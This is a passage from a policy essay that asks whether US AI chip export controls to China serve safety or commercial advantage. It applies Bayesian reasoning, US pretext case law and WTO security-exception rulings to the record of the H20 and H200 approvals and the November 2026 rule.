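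The test is less conclusive for many controls. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* concedes that the safety case for holding back China's frontier models isn't clear, because current models seem well below the threshold for danger. That judgement may already be out of date, since PYMNTS reports that the government halted the launch of an Anthropic model in June 2026 over cybersecurity concerns. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests selling China no chips but giving Chinese companies broad access to rented ones, with monitoring for dangerous work. If this protected people as well as a complete ban, insisting on the ban would look a lot like insisting on scrubbers.

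But someone who wants a lead for safety's sake would reject the proposal, because it would let Chinese developers catch up. Monitored renting also has bootleggers. AI Frontiers, which favours renting over selling, points out that renting would give American cloud companies continuing revenue. To say whose interest the terms fit, one therefore has to decide first what the danger is and whether monitoring would detect it.

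When the test finds a suspicious term, that is a reason to doubt the term but not the whole rule. Ackerman and Hassler's criticism of forced scrubbing was not an argument for letting power plants emit unlimited sulphur. Likewise, doubts about the Malaysian exemption in the November rule are a reason to change the exemption, not to drop the rule.

Supporters of a good rule may also have to accept a suspicious term to get it passed. Environmentalists in 1977 may have needed votes from coal states, and safety researchers now need votes from China hawks, who have little reason to let Chinese companies earn access to chips by taking precautions. Accepting such a term can be right if the rule would still do enough good and nothing better could pass. Safety researchers who accept one can openly defend it as a compromise. If they tell Chinese colleagues that the hawks' terms are there for safety,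 those colleagues will have good reason to doubt what the researchers say about the danger.

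## Pretext as evidence and how courts test for it

Thomson and Scanlon think an official's motive doesn't in itself affect whether a chip control is permissible. But they would still want to know whether the danger is real, and outsiders often can't check. The evidence may be secret intelligence, or tests of an AI model that only its developer and a few officials have seen. An official in Jakarta deciding whether to help enforce the November rule must rely partly on Washington's word, so it matters to her what Washington stands to gain.

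### What a warning is worth

Suppose she starts out thinking that the danger is as likely to be real as not, and then hears a warning from a state with nothing to gain. She thinks such a state would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and, since anyone can make a mistake, with probability 0.1 if it weren't. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives her new odds:

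odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it isn't)

Her odds were 1 to 1, so they are now 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9 to 1. Her belief that the danger is real rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

Now suppose the warning comes from a state that would profit if she believed it, and she thinks such a state would give the warning with probability 0.6 even if it were false. Her new odds are 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5 to 1, so her belief rises only to 0.6. If she had started with a belief of 0.1, the disinterested warning would have raised it to 0.5 and the self-interested one to about 0.14.

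Self-interest makes the warning much weaker evidence of danger, but the warning still slightly supports the claim that the danger is real. Even if a state would warn just as readily whether or not the danger existed, its warning would leave an observer's belief unchanged. So a critic can't conclude that the danger is unreal just because Washington profits from warning about it. He would need other evidence, or a reason to think that Washington is more likely to warn when there is no danger.

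The speaker's interest also matters less as other evidence comes in. For example, an Indonesian laboratory might get test results that are 20 times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not.

| Who warns her | Chance of a false warning | Belief after the warning | Belief after the warning and the test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state with nothing to gain | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| A state that profits | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
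| A state that would warn just as readily either way | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The choice of speaker made a difference of 0.4 before the tests and about 0.04 after them. The difference shrinks this way only if the laboratory did its own tests. If five allies repeat the same American briefing, she learns little beyond what was in the briefing.

Without a laboratory, she can look at whether the warning state also restricts itself. Suppose the profiting state also sets a limit that holds back its own AI developers, and that it is five times as likely to do this if the danger is real. Her odds rise from 1.5 to 7.5, and her belief rises to 7.5 ÷ 8.5, or about 0.88, almost as high as if a disinterested state had warned her. The factor of five depends on how much the limit holds those developers back, though. If a government caps training runs at a size none of its companies can afford, the cap doesn't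 restrict them, and the government could easily impose it whether or not there was any danger.

Restraint that sacrifices a government's own interests is also only indirect evidence of danger. It suggests that the government believes its own warning, but that belief is useful evidence only if the government is in a position to know. The United States made enormous sacrifices to disarm Iraq in 2003, and the weapons weren't there. Courts use the legal tests for pretext to judge whether officials mean what they say, so the tests can't show that sincere officials are right.

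### What American courts look for

American judges disagree about when a bad purpose invalidates a rule, but they have a well-developed method for finding one. It comes from a dispute in a Chicago suburb, where a nonprofit developer wanted to build racially integrated housing for people on low and moderate incomes. The village refused to rezone the land, which it had reserved for single-family homes. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), Justice Lewis Powell listed evidence that can reveal a discriminatory purpose:

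- a heavier burden on one group than on others;
- the history behind the decision, especially earlier decisions that officials took for bad reasons;
- the particular events that led up to it;
- departures from the usual procedure;
- departures in substance, where the considerations that officials normally treat as important pointed the other way;
- what officials said at the time, in meetings, minutes and reports.

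The village won. It had zoned the land for single-family homes since 1959 and had handled the application in the usual way. Powell said the case would have been very different if the village had allowed apartments there until it heard about the developer's plans.

Powell also had a rule for mixed motives. The challengers only had to show that discrimination was one of the village's motivating purposes, even if it wasn't the main one. The village could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without that purpose. This is the same counterfactual question that separates the structures of mixed motive, but Powell's rule puts the burden of proof on the government, which is sensible because the government has the files.

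The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows what those files can contain. The defendant was the Commerce Department, which also houses the Bureau of Industry and Security. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

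The government had agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record, and that material didn't support this account. Ross started working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director didn't know why he wanted it but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get a request for the question from two offices that deal with security and immigration and have nothing to do with the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights staff showed interest only after Ross himself had contacted the attorney general, and Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the letter making the request. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting better data, the Justice Department declined.

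Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that the voting-rights reason, the only one Ross had given, "seems to have been contrived". The Court sent the decision back for a better explanation. Earlier in the opinion, Roberts had found Ross's choice to ask about citizenship reasonable on the evidence, and the Court didn't hold that asking was wrong. A reason can therefore be good enough to support a decision and still be a pretext. The administration soon dropped the question, and the Congressional Research Service (2019) thought this probably made the remaining lawsuits moot.

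Roberts limited the ruling by saying that courts may not reject an agency's stated reason just because it also had unstated ones. He accepted that politics, interest groups and foreign relations routinely influence such decisions. Judges may normally look beyond the official record only after a strong showing of bad faith. A chip control that officials adopted partly for safety and partly for market share would easily pass this test, even if they mentioned only safety.

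Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for three justices, thought even this went too far. He said the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason. He also warned that political opponents can easily accuse officials of pretext, and that courts would face endless disputes about motive. His worry is fair, since nearly every important policy has someone who profits from it. But the Court relied on an unusual record of staff going from office to office looking for a reason, rather than on the accusation.

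The ruling gives little direct help in challenging export controls. Ross lost under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to give reasons for their decisions, and Congress has exempted the Bureau's export-control work from that kind of review. A foreign company is even less likely to see the Bureau's internal emails. But it can look at a rule's timing, its terms and any break with normal practice, which are all on Powell's list and mostly public.

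### Disguised restrictions on trade

Trade law deals with the same suspicion between states. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, restricts bans and quotas on trade. Article XX makes exceptions for measures that serve purposes such as protecting human life or conserving natural resources. But a state may not apply such a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or as a "disguised restriction on international trade".

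WTO adjudicators look for pretext mainly in a measure's design and structure, because they don't expect to sort through everything legislators had in mind. When Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos, the panel reasoned that a ban on any product naturally helps the makers of substitutes, so some benefit to French companies didn't show that the ban was protectionist. By the same reasoning, extra sales for American cloud companies wouldn't be enough to show that a chip control was protectionist.

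A government with a sincere purpose can still lose. In the 1990s, the United States banned shrimp from countries that didn't require boats to use a device that lets sea turtles escape from the nets. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim. But American officials had turned away shrimp caught with the device if the boat came from a country without the right law, and they had negotiated seriously with only some exporting countries. The United States lost in 1998 because of how it had applied the ban, and the Appellate Body didn't need to decide whether officials secretly wanted to protect American shrimpers. The United States then made its programme more flexible and won when Malaysia challenged it again.

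Security measures have their own exception, Article XXI, which the drafters saw could be abused. An American delegate told the negotiators in 1947 that the exception couldn't be so broad that countries would use "the guise of security" for measures that really had a commercial purpose. Four years later, Congress restricted imports of foreign dairy products, citing essential security interests. Canada's representative remarked that national security seemed to have little connection with cheese, and the American government conceded that the restrictions broke the agreement. In response, the other members let the Netherlands limit its imports of American wheat flour, and renewed the permission every year until 1959.

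### Russia's detour through Belarus

The WTO's *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first panel ruling on what the security exception means. Russia had banned some Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and had made other cargo enter from Belarus instead of directly from Ukraine. When Ukraine complained, Russia replied that these were security measures and that the panel had no power to review them.

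Article XXI lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must also fall within a listed category. The categories are nuclear materials, arms and other supplies for a military establishment, and action in wartime or some "other emergency in international relations". Russia argued that the exception was entirely self-judging, meaning that the state invoking it decides whether all its conditions are met, and the United States took a similar position. The panel disagreed and reviewed Russia's claim in steps:

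1. The panel decides for itself whether the action falls within a listed category. It found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014.
2. The state generally decides what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith. It may not simply relabel ordinary trade interests as security interests, and it must describe the interests well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more detail the state has to give.
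3. The measures must be at least plausible as protection for those interests. They fail if they are too remote from the emergency, or unrelated to it.
4. If the measures pass, the state alone judges whether they are necessary. The panel doesn't ask whether a gentler measure would have worked, as it would under Article XX.

Russia told the WTO panel very little about the emergency. It described it as a "hypothetical question", apparently to avoid disclosing secrets, and then pointed to a trade report in which Ukraine itself had mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel found this minimally satisfactory because the conflict was so well known, and Russia won.

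Ukraine had argued that Russia was punishing it for signing a trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that the 2016 restrictions were a direct response to that agreement but called this only a partial explanation. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) is more critical, finding "obvious economic motivations" for the restrictions and questioning whether Russia acted in good faith. If this is right, the plausibility test allowed a measure with a strong commercial purpose. The test wasn't designed to weigh motives against each other, so a state with a real conflict and a commercial motive can pass it easily.

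It can still rule out a measure with no real connection to security. The following year, a panel considered Qatar's complaint against Saudi Arabia. The panel's report is included in the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025), a collection of teaching materials. Saudi Arabia had cut relations with Qatar and kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, and the panel accepted that this could plausibly protect Saudi security. But Saudi Arabia had also failed to prosecute a pirate channel that was copying the broadcaster's programmes, and the panel couldn't see how that protected Saudi security.

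In 2022, other WTO panels rejected the United States' argument that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium and its rule that goods from Hong Kong carry a "China" label. In each dispute, the panel found no emergency grave enough to justify the measures. The United States appealed, but the Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the US government blocks the appointment of its members, so the rulings are not binding.

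*The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) finds that every WTO panel to consider the question has disagreed with the American view that claims under the security exception are self-judging. The United States has now asked WTO members to adopt that view. Under a proposal quoted in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), each state would decide whether its action is necessary and whether a listed circumstance exists, and a panel could only note that the state had invoked the exception.

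The American view has a serious argument behind it. During the 1982 Falklands conflict, the American representative said no country could take part in the GATT if that meant giving up every non-military means of protecting its security. Trade judges also have no intelligence services. But a state that refuses all review loses a way to show it is sincere. The South Centre's *The IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) adds that complete self-judgment would mostly benefit countries powerful enough to use security claims this way. The South Centre is an organisation of developing countries, so it has an interest too.

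### China's complaint about the chip rules

China challenged the October 2022 chip controls at the WTO on 12 December that year, in a dispute known as DS615. *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, a page kept by the Office of the United States Trade Representative, lists China's claims, including that the controls break the rules against discriminating between trading partners and against restricting exports.

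The WTO case against the US chip controls began with a request for consultations, which a complainant must make before asking for a panel. Taiwan and Russia asked to join the talks. In its reply to Taiwan, USTR reserved the US position that WTO dispute settlement can't review national security issues. In January 2026, USTR still listed the case as pending, with no panel and no entry later than February 2023. So no WTO panel has yet tested the stated reasons for the controls.

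GATT members considered a similar complaint in 1949. The United States required licences for exports to Eastern Europe so that it could block goods that would add to the region's "military potential". Czechoslovakia objected that the phrase could cover practically anything. American officials refused to name the most strategic goods, but they produced figures for approved licences to show that they were being selective. Seventeen members voted against the complaint, and only Czechoslovakia voted for it. But the voters were governments, many of them American allies, and Britain's representative said every country must be the final judge of its own security. The vote is therefore weak evidence of whether the controls were well aimed.

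### Six tests and how they go wrong

An ally or a rival can adapt these methods without waiting for a court. It can ask of any AI control:

- Does the rule fit the stated danger, in what it exempts as well as in what it covers?
- Would a gentler measure have worked as well, and did officials consider it?
- Does the government accept costly limits on its own developers?
- Does it refuse to give up the control in return for something unrelated to safety?
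- Do the rule and the reason for it stay the same until the danger or the evidence changes?
- Can outsiders check the evidence and the way officials apply the rule?

The fit between a rule and the danger it is meant to address is usually the easiest thing to examine, because the rule is public. But competent lawyers can draft a pretext that fits perfectly, and almost any rule fits if officials describe the danger broadly enough. In 1975, Sweden limited imports of shoes and rubber boots, saying it needed its own factories in case of war. Soldiers do need boots, but Sweden had also said that its shoe industry was in serious difficulty.

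Asking about gentler alternatives would have helped in the census case, where the Justice Department wouldn't even discuss them. But the comparison can be unfair. In the early 1970s, three senior GATT officials told Austria to drop its restrictions on imported penicillin, pointing out that other countries managed without them. Austria defended the restrictions as a way to secure a local supply for emergencies. It was a neutral country between two military blocs and couldn't count on allies to supply it, so what worked for others might not have worked for Austria. Suggesting a stockpile would have been a better objection, since that might have been enough. Similarly, inspections are an alternative to a chip ban only if the inspectors would find what they were looking for.

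Self-restraint raised the Indonesian official's belief from 0.6 to 0.88, but its absence is harder to interpret. A government may sincerely fear powerful AI and still let its own companies race ahead because it fears a rival's AI even more. Or it may think the technology is dangerous only when others have it, as a police force that carries guns may still want to disarm burglars. Restraint also doesn't show that a government is worried about AI if it has another cause, such as an electricity grid that can't cope with new data centres.

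If Washington lifted a chip control in exchange for a trade concession, others could reasonably infer that it had never thought the danger was very great, since few people would give up a fire regulation for cheaper goods. But the danger may have shrunk since the control was imposed. Austria, for example, finally gave up its penicillin restrictions in December 1990, during trade negotiations and at the request of the United States, just as the Cold War was ending. A refusal to trade can also mislead, because a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival will refuse too. Its response to an agreement that protected everyone without giving anyone a lead would reveal more about its motive.

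Consistency helped the village of Arlington Heights, which had followed the same zoning policy for years. Sweden weakened its claim that it needed shoe quotas for national security when it announced in 1977 that it would end those on leather and plastic shoes, because its wartime need for shoes had presumably not changed. But a government can repeat a pretext for decades, and a sincere government should change its rules when it learns something new. Elections complicate this further, because one administration may impose a control for safety and the next may keep the same text for commercial reasons.

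Openness to outside checking is the most useful of these because it can produce evidence about both the danger and the government's sincerity. It is also the one an honest government may have the best excuse for failing. Publishing the evidence could expose an intelligence source or, if the evidence shows how an AI model helps to design a virus, teach people to design one. A confidential review by experts whom both sides trust would avoid most of these risks. A government can fake openness too, by choosing friendly reviewers or showing them only the cases that support its claim.

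The answers also overlap, so adding them up can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a control covers harmless weather forecasting, and a narrower rule would have spared it. The poor fit and the neglected alternative are then the same fact. If each finding is three times as likely when the safety reason is a pretext, multiplying them gives odds of nine to one from evidence that supports only three to one. A badly fitting exemption together with an internal memo asking staff to come up with a rationale would be much stronger evidence, since a drafting mistake could explain the exemption but not the memo.

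## What the record of AI chip controls shows about purpose

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China for more than four years, under two presidents, so outsiders now have a long record to compare with the stated reasons. Officials mostly cite military and technological advantage, while advocates also cite preventing catastrophe. These purposes need separate tests because the same decision can fit one well and the other badly.

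### Dangerous until something better comes along

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) called its national security objectives "focused", but the target soon grew. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the December 2024 rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, because the Bureau saw both as substantial security risks. One can defend this as a military measure, since a factory that makes phone chips may also make missile chips, but restricting a whole industry also hinders a great deal of harmless work.

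In November 2026, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, to China in two or three years, when Nvidia would have something better. He called the older chips already on sale "semi-obsolete", as The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reports. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had suggested the same a year earlier, in an interview covered by Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*.

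This policy suits a government that wants to stay ahead, but not one that fears what a given amount of computing power can do. A Blackwell chip will be as fast in 2029 as it is now, and it will probably be more useful to someone designing a virus, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. Newer chips in American hands would make the old ones less dangerous only if they were used to improve defences, for example by finding software flaws before attackers did. That is plausible for cyberattacks and conventional war, where the outcome depends on relative strength, but much less plausible for an AI system that escapes its operators' control.

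The November rule's exemption for American companies fits poorly with the stated fear of diversion. If an American company buys a Malaysian data centre, new chips no longer need a licence, even if the building, staff and customers stay the same. American prosecutors can reach the new parent's executives more easily, but the old owner could not have got the exemption even by posting a bond and letting inspectors count the chips.

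### Gentler rules for some

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that chip controls alone will largely fail because smuggling is widespread and developers can make models more efficient. It discusses alternatives to relying on hardware, including limits on the computing power available for training, checks on cloud customers, and controls on who can query a powerful model and at what scale. But it would keep chip controls and add these measures, so its argument shows that the controls are insufficient, not excessive.

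The November rule itself is better evidence that Washington passed over a less restrictive measure. As A&O Shearman explain, the rule revoked a Bureau scheme that let data centres earn general approval in advance by meeting security conditions. Yet the rule still lets chips go to the United Arab Emirates without a licence if the only companies involved are certain preapproved ones, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). If preapproval works there, a Malaysian company can reasonably ask why it wouldn't work in Malaysia.

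WOKV's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reports that Malaysia was investigating possible diversion itself and had said it would not let anyone use the country to evade export controls. The Emirati government may have given assurances that Malaysia hasn't, but a government concerned only with diversion would have been keen to find out what assurances Malaysia could offer.

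### The lead as a safety measure

Washington has done little to restrain its own developers. The November rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on sending model weights abroad. On 20 November, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

Some evidence points the other way. The administration cut off access to Anthropic's leading models for a few weeks in June 2026. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, also agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That agreement binds American forces as well as Chinese ones, but it probably restricts them little, since few generals want to hand a major operation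 over to a machine. Mint reports Trump's remark that both leaders want regulation, but the remark would be stronger evidence if he had named a rule that American companies would find expensive.

The lack of restraint has a serious defence, which is that staying ahead is itself a way to stay safe:

1. Somebody will probably build AI that is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, whether or not the United States does.
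2. Whoever builds it first can afford to be careful only if no rival is close behind.
3. American developers would use such a lead to be careful.
4. Chip controls lengthen the American lead.
5. So chip controls make a catastrophe less likely.

If this is right, an official who cares only about safety would still talk about winning. The fourth premise has some support. Mint's *AI chip curbs trigger rare public fight* reports that when American technology companies fought the AI Diffusion Rule, they and the China hawks agreed that the earlier controls had at least hindered Chinese AI. Chatham House agrees that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek still released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals.

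The middle premises are weaker. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing to build AI smarter than humans is dangerous in three ways. The United States might lose. A state that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might start a war or hand nuclear decisions to machines. And developers might cut corners and lose control of what they built. They also think China doesn't yet appear determined to race, so an American attempt to win could provoke China into racing.

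Much of this counts against racing rather than against chip controls. Someone who wants a lead in order to slow down can agree with nearly all of it. But they have to explain why China would treat the lead as a safety measure when Trump writes, as Rendall and colleagues quote him, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If China's leaders believe him, they will spend more to catch up, and the controls will provide less time than intended.

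Bessent's argument for a lead also differs from Dario Amodei's. Bessent wants better models than the attackers have, not time for safety research, and that requires American companies to keep going as fast as they can. This is a reasonable defence policy against hackers, but it does not address the possibility that an American system gets out of control.

Bessent also said that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. An official who wanted the lead in order to gain time might conclude that the United States already had some. One could reply that Chinese models are much closer to American ones than Chinese chips are, but would then need to say how large a lead in models would be enough.

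### What Washington sold, and for what

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, keeping it weak enough to comply with the Biden administration's rules. In spring 2025 the Trump administration stopped its export. By July, while seeking leverage in trade talks, the administration had promised to approve the sales, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that the resumption was part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. The administration's willingness to bargain over the ban casts doubt on whether security required it.

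Security experts were urging officials to reconsider the licences, but the Reuters report relayed in Liberal.gr's *Το υπουργείο Εμπορίου των ΗΠΑ φέρεται να καθυστερεί τις άδειες* attributed the delays in issuing them to lost staff and a breakdown in communication with industry. Some of what looks like deliberate policy is therefore the result of administrative problems.

The US government also required companies selling these weakened chips to China to hand over 15 per cent of the revenue, according to Tom's Hardware. A payment doesn't make a chip any less dangerous, so accepting one makes the safety justification harder to trust. A charge can serve safety if it discourages sales, as a tobacco tax does, but then the government should be pleased when nobody buys. The simplest explanation is that officials didn't think the H20 was very dangerous, which makes it harder to explain why they had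 banned it a few months earlier.

In December 2025, Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both meet these limits.

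Some of the conditions look like security measures. The exporter must certify that no prohibited military user is involved, list remote users from China and several other countries, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips. The buyer must screen its own customers.

Other conditions protect American supply. Exports may not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed 50 per cent of shipments of that product to American customers, so if Nvidia delivers a million H200s at home, it may send up to 500,000 to China. This cap rises with American demand, but the danger from a Chinese weapons laboratory doesn't fall when Americans buy more chips. The cap makes more sense as a way to keep China behind, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says the conditions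 should ensure that China's computing capabilities don't exceed those of the United States. Washington also kept a financial interest in the sales by putting a 25 per cent tariff on the H200.

By 11 May 2026 the Bureau had approved 879,868 of these chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional report described in the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The table compares some of those approvals with the November rule's threshold for rented computing, about 750 H100s. It counts every chip as an H200, which has the same processing performance as an H100.

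| Buyer | Chips approved | Multiple of the November rental threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 200 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 100 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 57 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 5 |

The Defense Department has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military. Chips sold to them are also harder to take back than rented ones, because an owner can cut off a renter's access. A government that considered computing power in these companies' hands a grave military danger seems unlikely to have approved so much of it.

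However, the Bureau refused much of what the companies requested in those applications, approving only about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips they had asked to sell. Approval also did not guarantee a sale. Nvidia said in November that its shipments had been limited and that it had stopped them. Beijing was partly responsible, because it had capped the number of chips that Chinese companies could buy.

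### Off the table

In September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the American side had taken "off the table" all export controls "that are national security issues". The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) found no mention of export controls in either government's account of the results. One would expect this of a government that won't trade safety for commercial concessions.

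But Greer's phrase covers only controls that the administration counts as security issues, so it would still be true if officials traded a control and stopped calling it a security issue. The administration was willing to suspend a control in November 2025, within weeks of the truce that Trump and Xi had reached in Busan, South Korea, under which both countries paused their escalating tariffs and export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put on hold a rule that extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to the subsidiaries they own, though the truce had not made those subsidiaries less dangerous.

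The November 2026 rule is better evidence for Greer's view. Washington issued it on the day Trump left for Asia, where he was due to meet Xi. In September, an adviser quoted by The Korea Times had warned that Chinese officials would see any new control as a breach of the truce and retaliate strongly. An administration that cared only about the trade deal would have waited a week. The Trump administration has also kept refusing to allow sales of Blackwell chips to China, despite Nvidia's lobbying and the money involved.

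### How the November rule came about

The timing of the November rule also had a domestic cause. Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, had reportedly bought more than $4 billion of the chips. On 13 November, Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the trade representative had for months favoured adding Megaspeed to an export-control list. He said Commerce "has the pen", in remarks reported by The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

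Three days later the new rule appeared, with an announcement that credited it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Morrison Foerster notes that people in Washington were expecting intense scrutiny from Congress. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its requirements, because 132 pages of export regulation could not have been drafted over a weekend. Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick over Nvidia* also reports Bessent saying that his deputy had been pushing for action on Megaspeed for months.

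Bessent also said Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. A week later he described the H200 as the best chip China could buy. He may have put the two chips in the same class, since they differ mainly in memory, but an ally trying to follow American policy would have had trouble telling which chips it allowed.

The Bureau has also changed its account of its own rules. It now says its October 2023 rule already prohibited renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. As The National Law Review points out, that rule didn't expressly say so, and in 2025 the Bureau announced it wouldn't enforce restrictions that would limit such rentals. Officials may have known about the danger in 2023, in which case they tolerated it for three years. If they learned about it later, saying so would have made them more convincing.

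None of this has to involve deceit. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added that he understood both sides. An official can believe that China is a danger and still think a crisis with it would be worse. Officials can also disagree about the effects of selling chips. When the administration cleared the H20, Republican Senator Todd Young told Semafor that he didn't want China to have leading chips, but worried that a ban would cede ground to Chinese chipmakers. That is a security argument for selling, but it has since weakened. The research firm TrendForce expected foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026, partly because Beijing prefers domestic chips.

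Inconsistent treatment of friendly countries can also have innocent causes. The November rule denies "authorized" status to chip designers based in Israel, and Holland & Knight expect this to cause immediate disruption. Israel is one of America's closest partners, so favouritism can't explain the denial. The drafters seem to have used an existing list of countries that doesn't include Israel.

### What outsiders can check

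The administration has been fairly open about how it applies the controls. Congress obtained company-by-company figures for approvals and refusals, which the Bureau cited as proof of its transparency. Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, and two senior Democrats demanded that he preserve his department's records on Nvidia.

It has been much less open about the danger. In the January rule's preamble, the Bureau calls the change necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, but doesn't explain why selling China an H200 was unsafe the day before the change, or why 21,000 is the right limit. The Bureau also adopted the rule without inviting public comment, as the law allows. It invited comments on the November rule for 60 days, but that rule took effect at the start of the comment period.

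An official in Jakarta can therefore find out how many chips Tencent was allowed to buy, but not what the Bureau thinks Tencent might do with them. She can use the published figures to judge whether Washington is sincere, but they contain almost no evidence about whether it is right.

### China's minerals

China also restricts exports and cites security reasons. It dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use, and of rare earths, which go into powerful magnets. In December 2024 it banned shipments of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, one day after Washington announced new chip rules. It tightened controls on several rare earths in April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs.

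The mineral ban partly fits a military purpose, since gallium is used in radar and germanium in night-vision equipment. But it also covered American makers of solar cells and optical fibre. China already required licences for both minerals, so it could have taken the gentler step of refusing them only for military uses. The test of self-restraint is less useful here, because China isn't warning that gallium is dangerous to everyone and so has no reason to use less of it.

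China's record of trading away export controls is worse than Washington's. It suspended the mineral ban for a year in November 2025 as part of the truce. *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. The two leaders had agreed to extend the truce until January, which explains the new date much better than any change in the risk from germanium's military uses.

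When China first suspended the ban, however, it kept a narrower ban on supplying American military users. This suggests that it saw the narrow ban as a security measure and the wide one as something to bargain with. China has given outsiders little evidence for either ban.

Beijing could reply that the bargaining was itself about security. If American chip controls weaken China's defences, a countermeasure that might get them lifted protects China, whether or not gallium is a danger to anyone. Washington can make the same argument about the H20, because American weapons need rare-earth magnets. Trading one security interest for another is less damning than waiving a safety rule for money. But the magnets have no bearing on engineered viruses or runaway AI, so this reply defends both governments' military reasons without supporting a claim to be protecting the world.

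### The purposes that the record can identify

The H200 approvals look bad on fit, trading and consistency, but they are one decision and should count about once. They are still hard to reconcile with a policy whose only aim is to keep computing power from China's military. The approvals, the 50 per cent cap and the plan to release Blackwell chips once Nvidia has something better together suggest that officials were managing how far behind China stays.

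Officials have said openly that they want this lead, so the controls as a whole are not a pretext for seeking it. Pretext is a more plausible charge against particular decisions. The H20 ban may be one, because the administration dropped it so quickly and then asked for a share of the revenue. The exemption for American-owned data centres may be another. The public record on these two decisions contains nothing like the internal files in the census case.

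The record also counts against the view that the controls exist to enrich American companies. Nvidia has lost sales in what could have been one of its largest markets, and companies such as Oracle publicly opposed the AI Diffusion Rule. American AI developers may well have benefited, but that doesn't show that officials imposed the controls to help them.

It is still unclear whether any official wanted the lead as a means to safety. Washington has done little to make American developers use the time the lead gives them for safety work, and nobody has publicly offered it a verified agreement that would give everyone that time without the lead. Until someone offers one, a government will impose much the same chip controls whether it wants to win or wants time to be careful.

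## Perceived pretext and rivals' willingness to cooperate on safety

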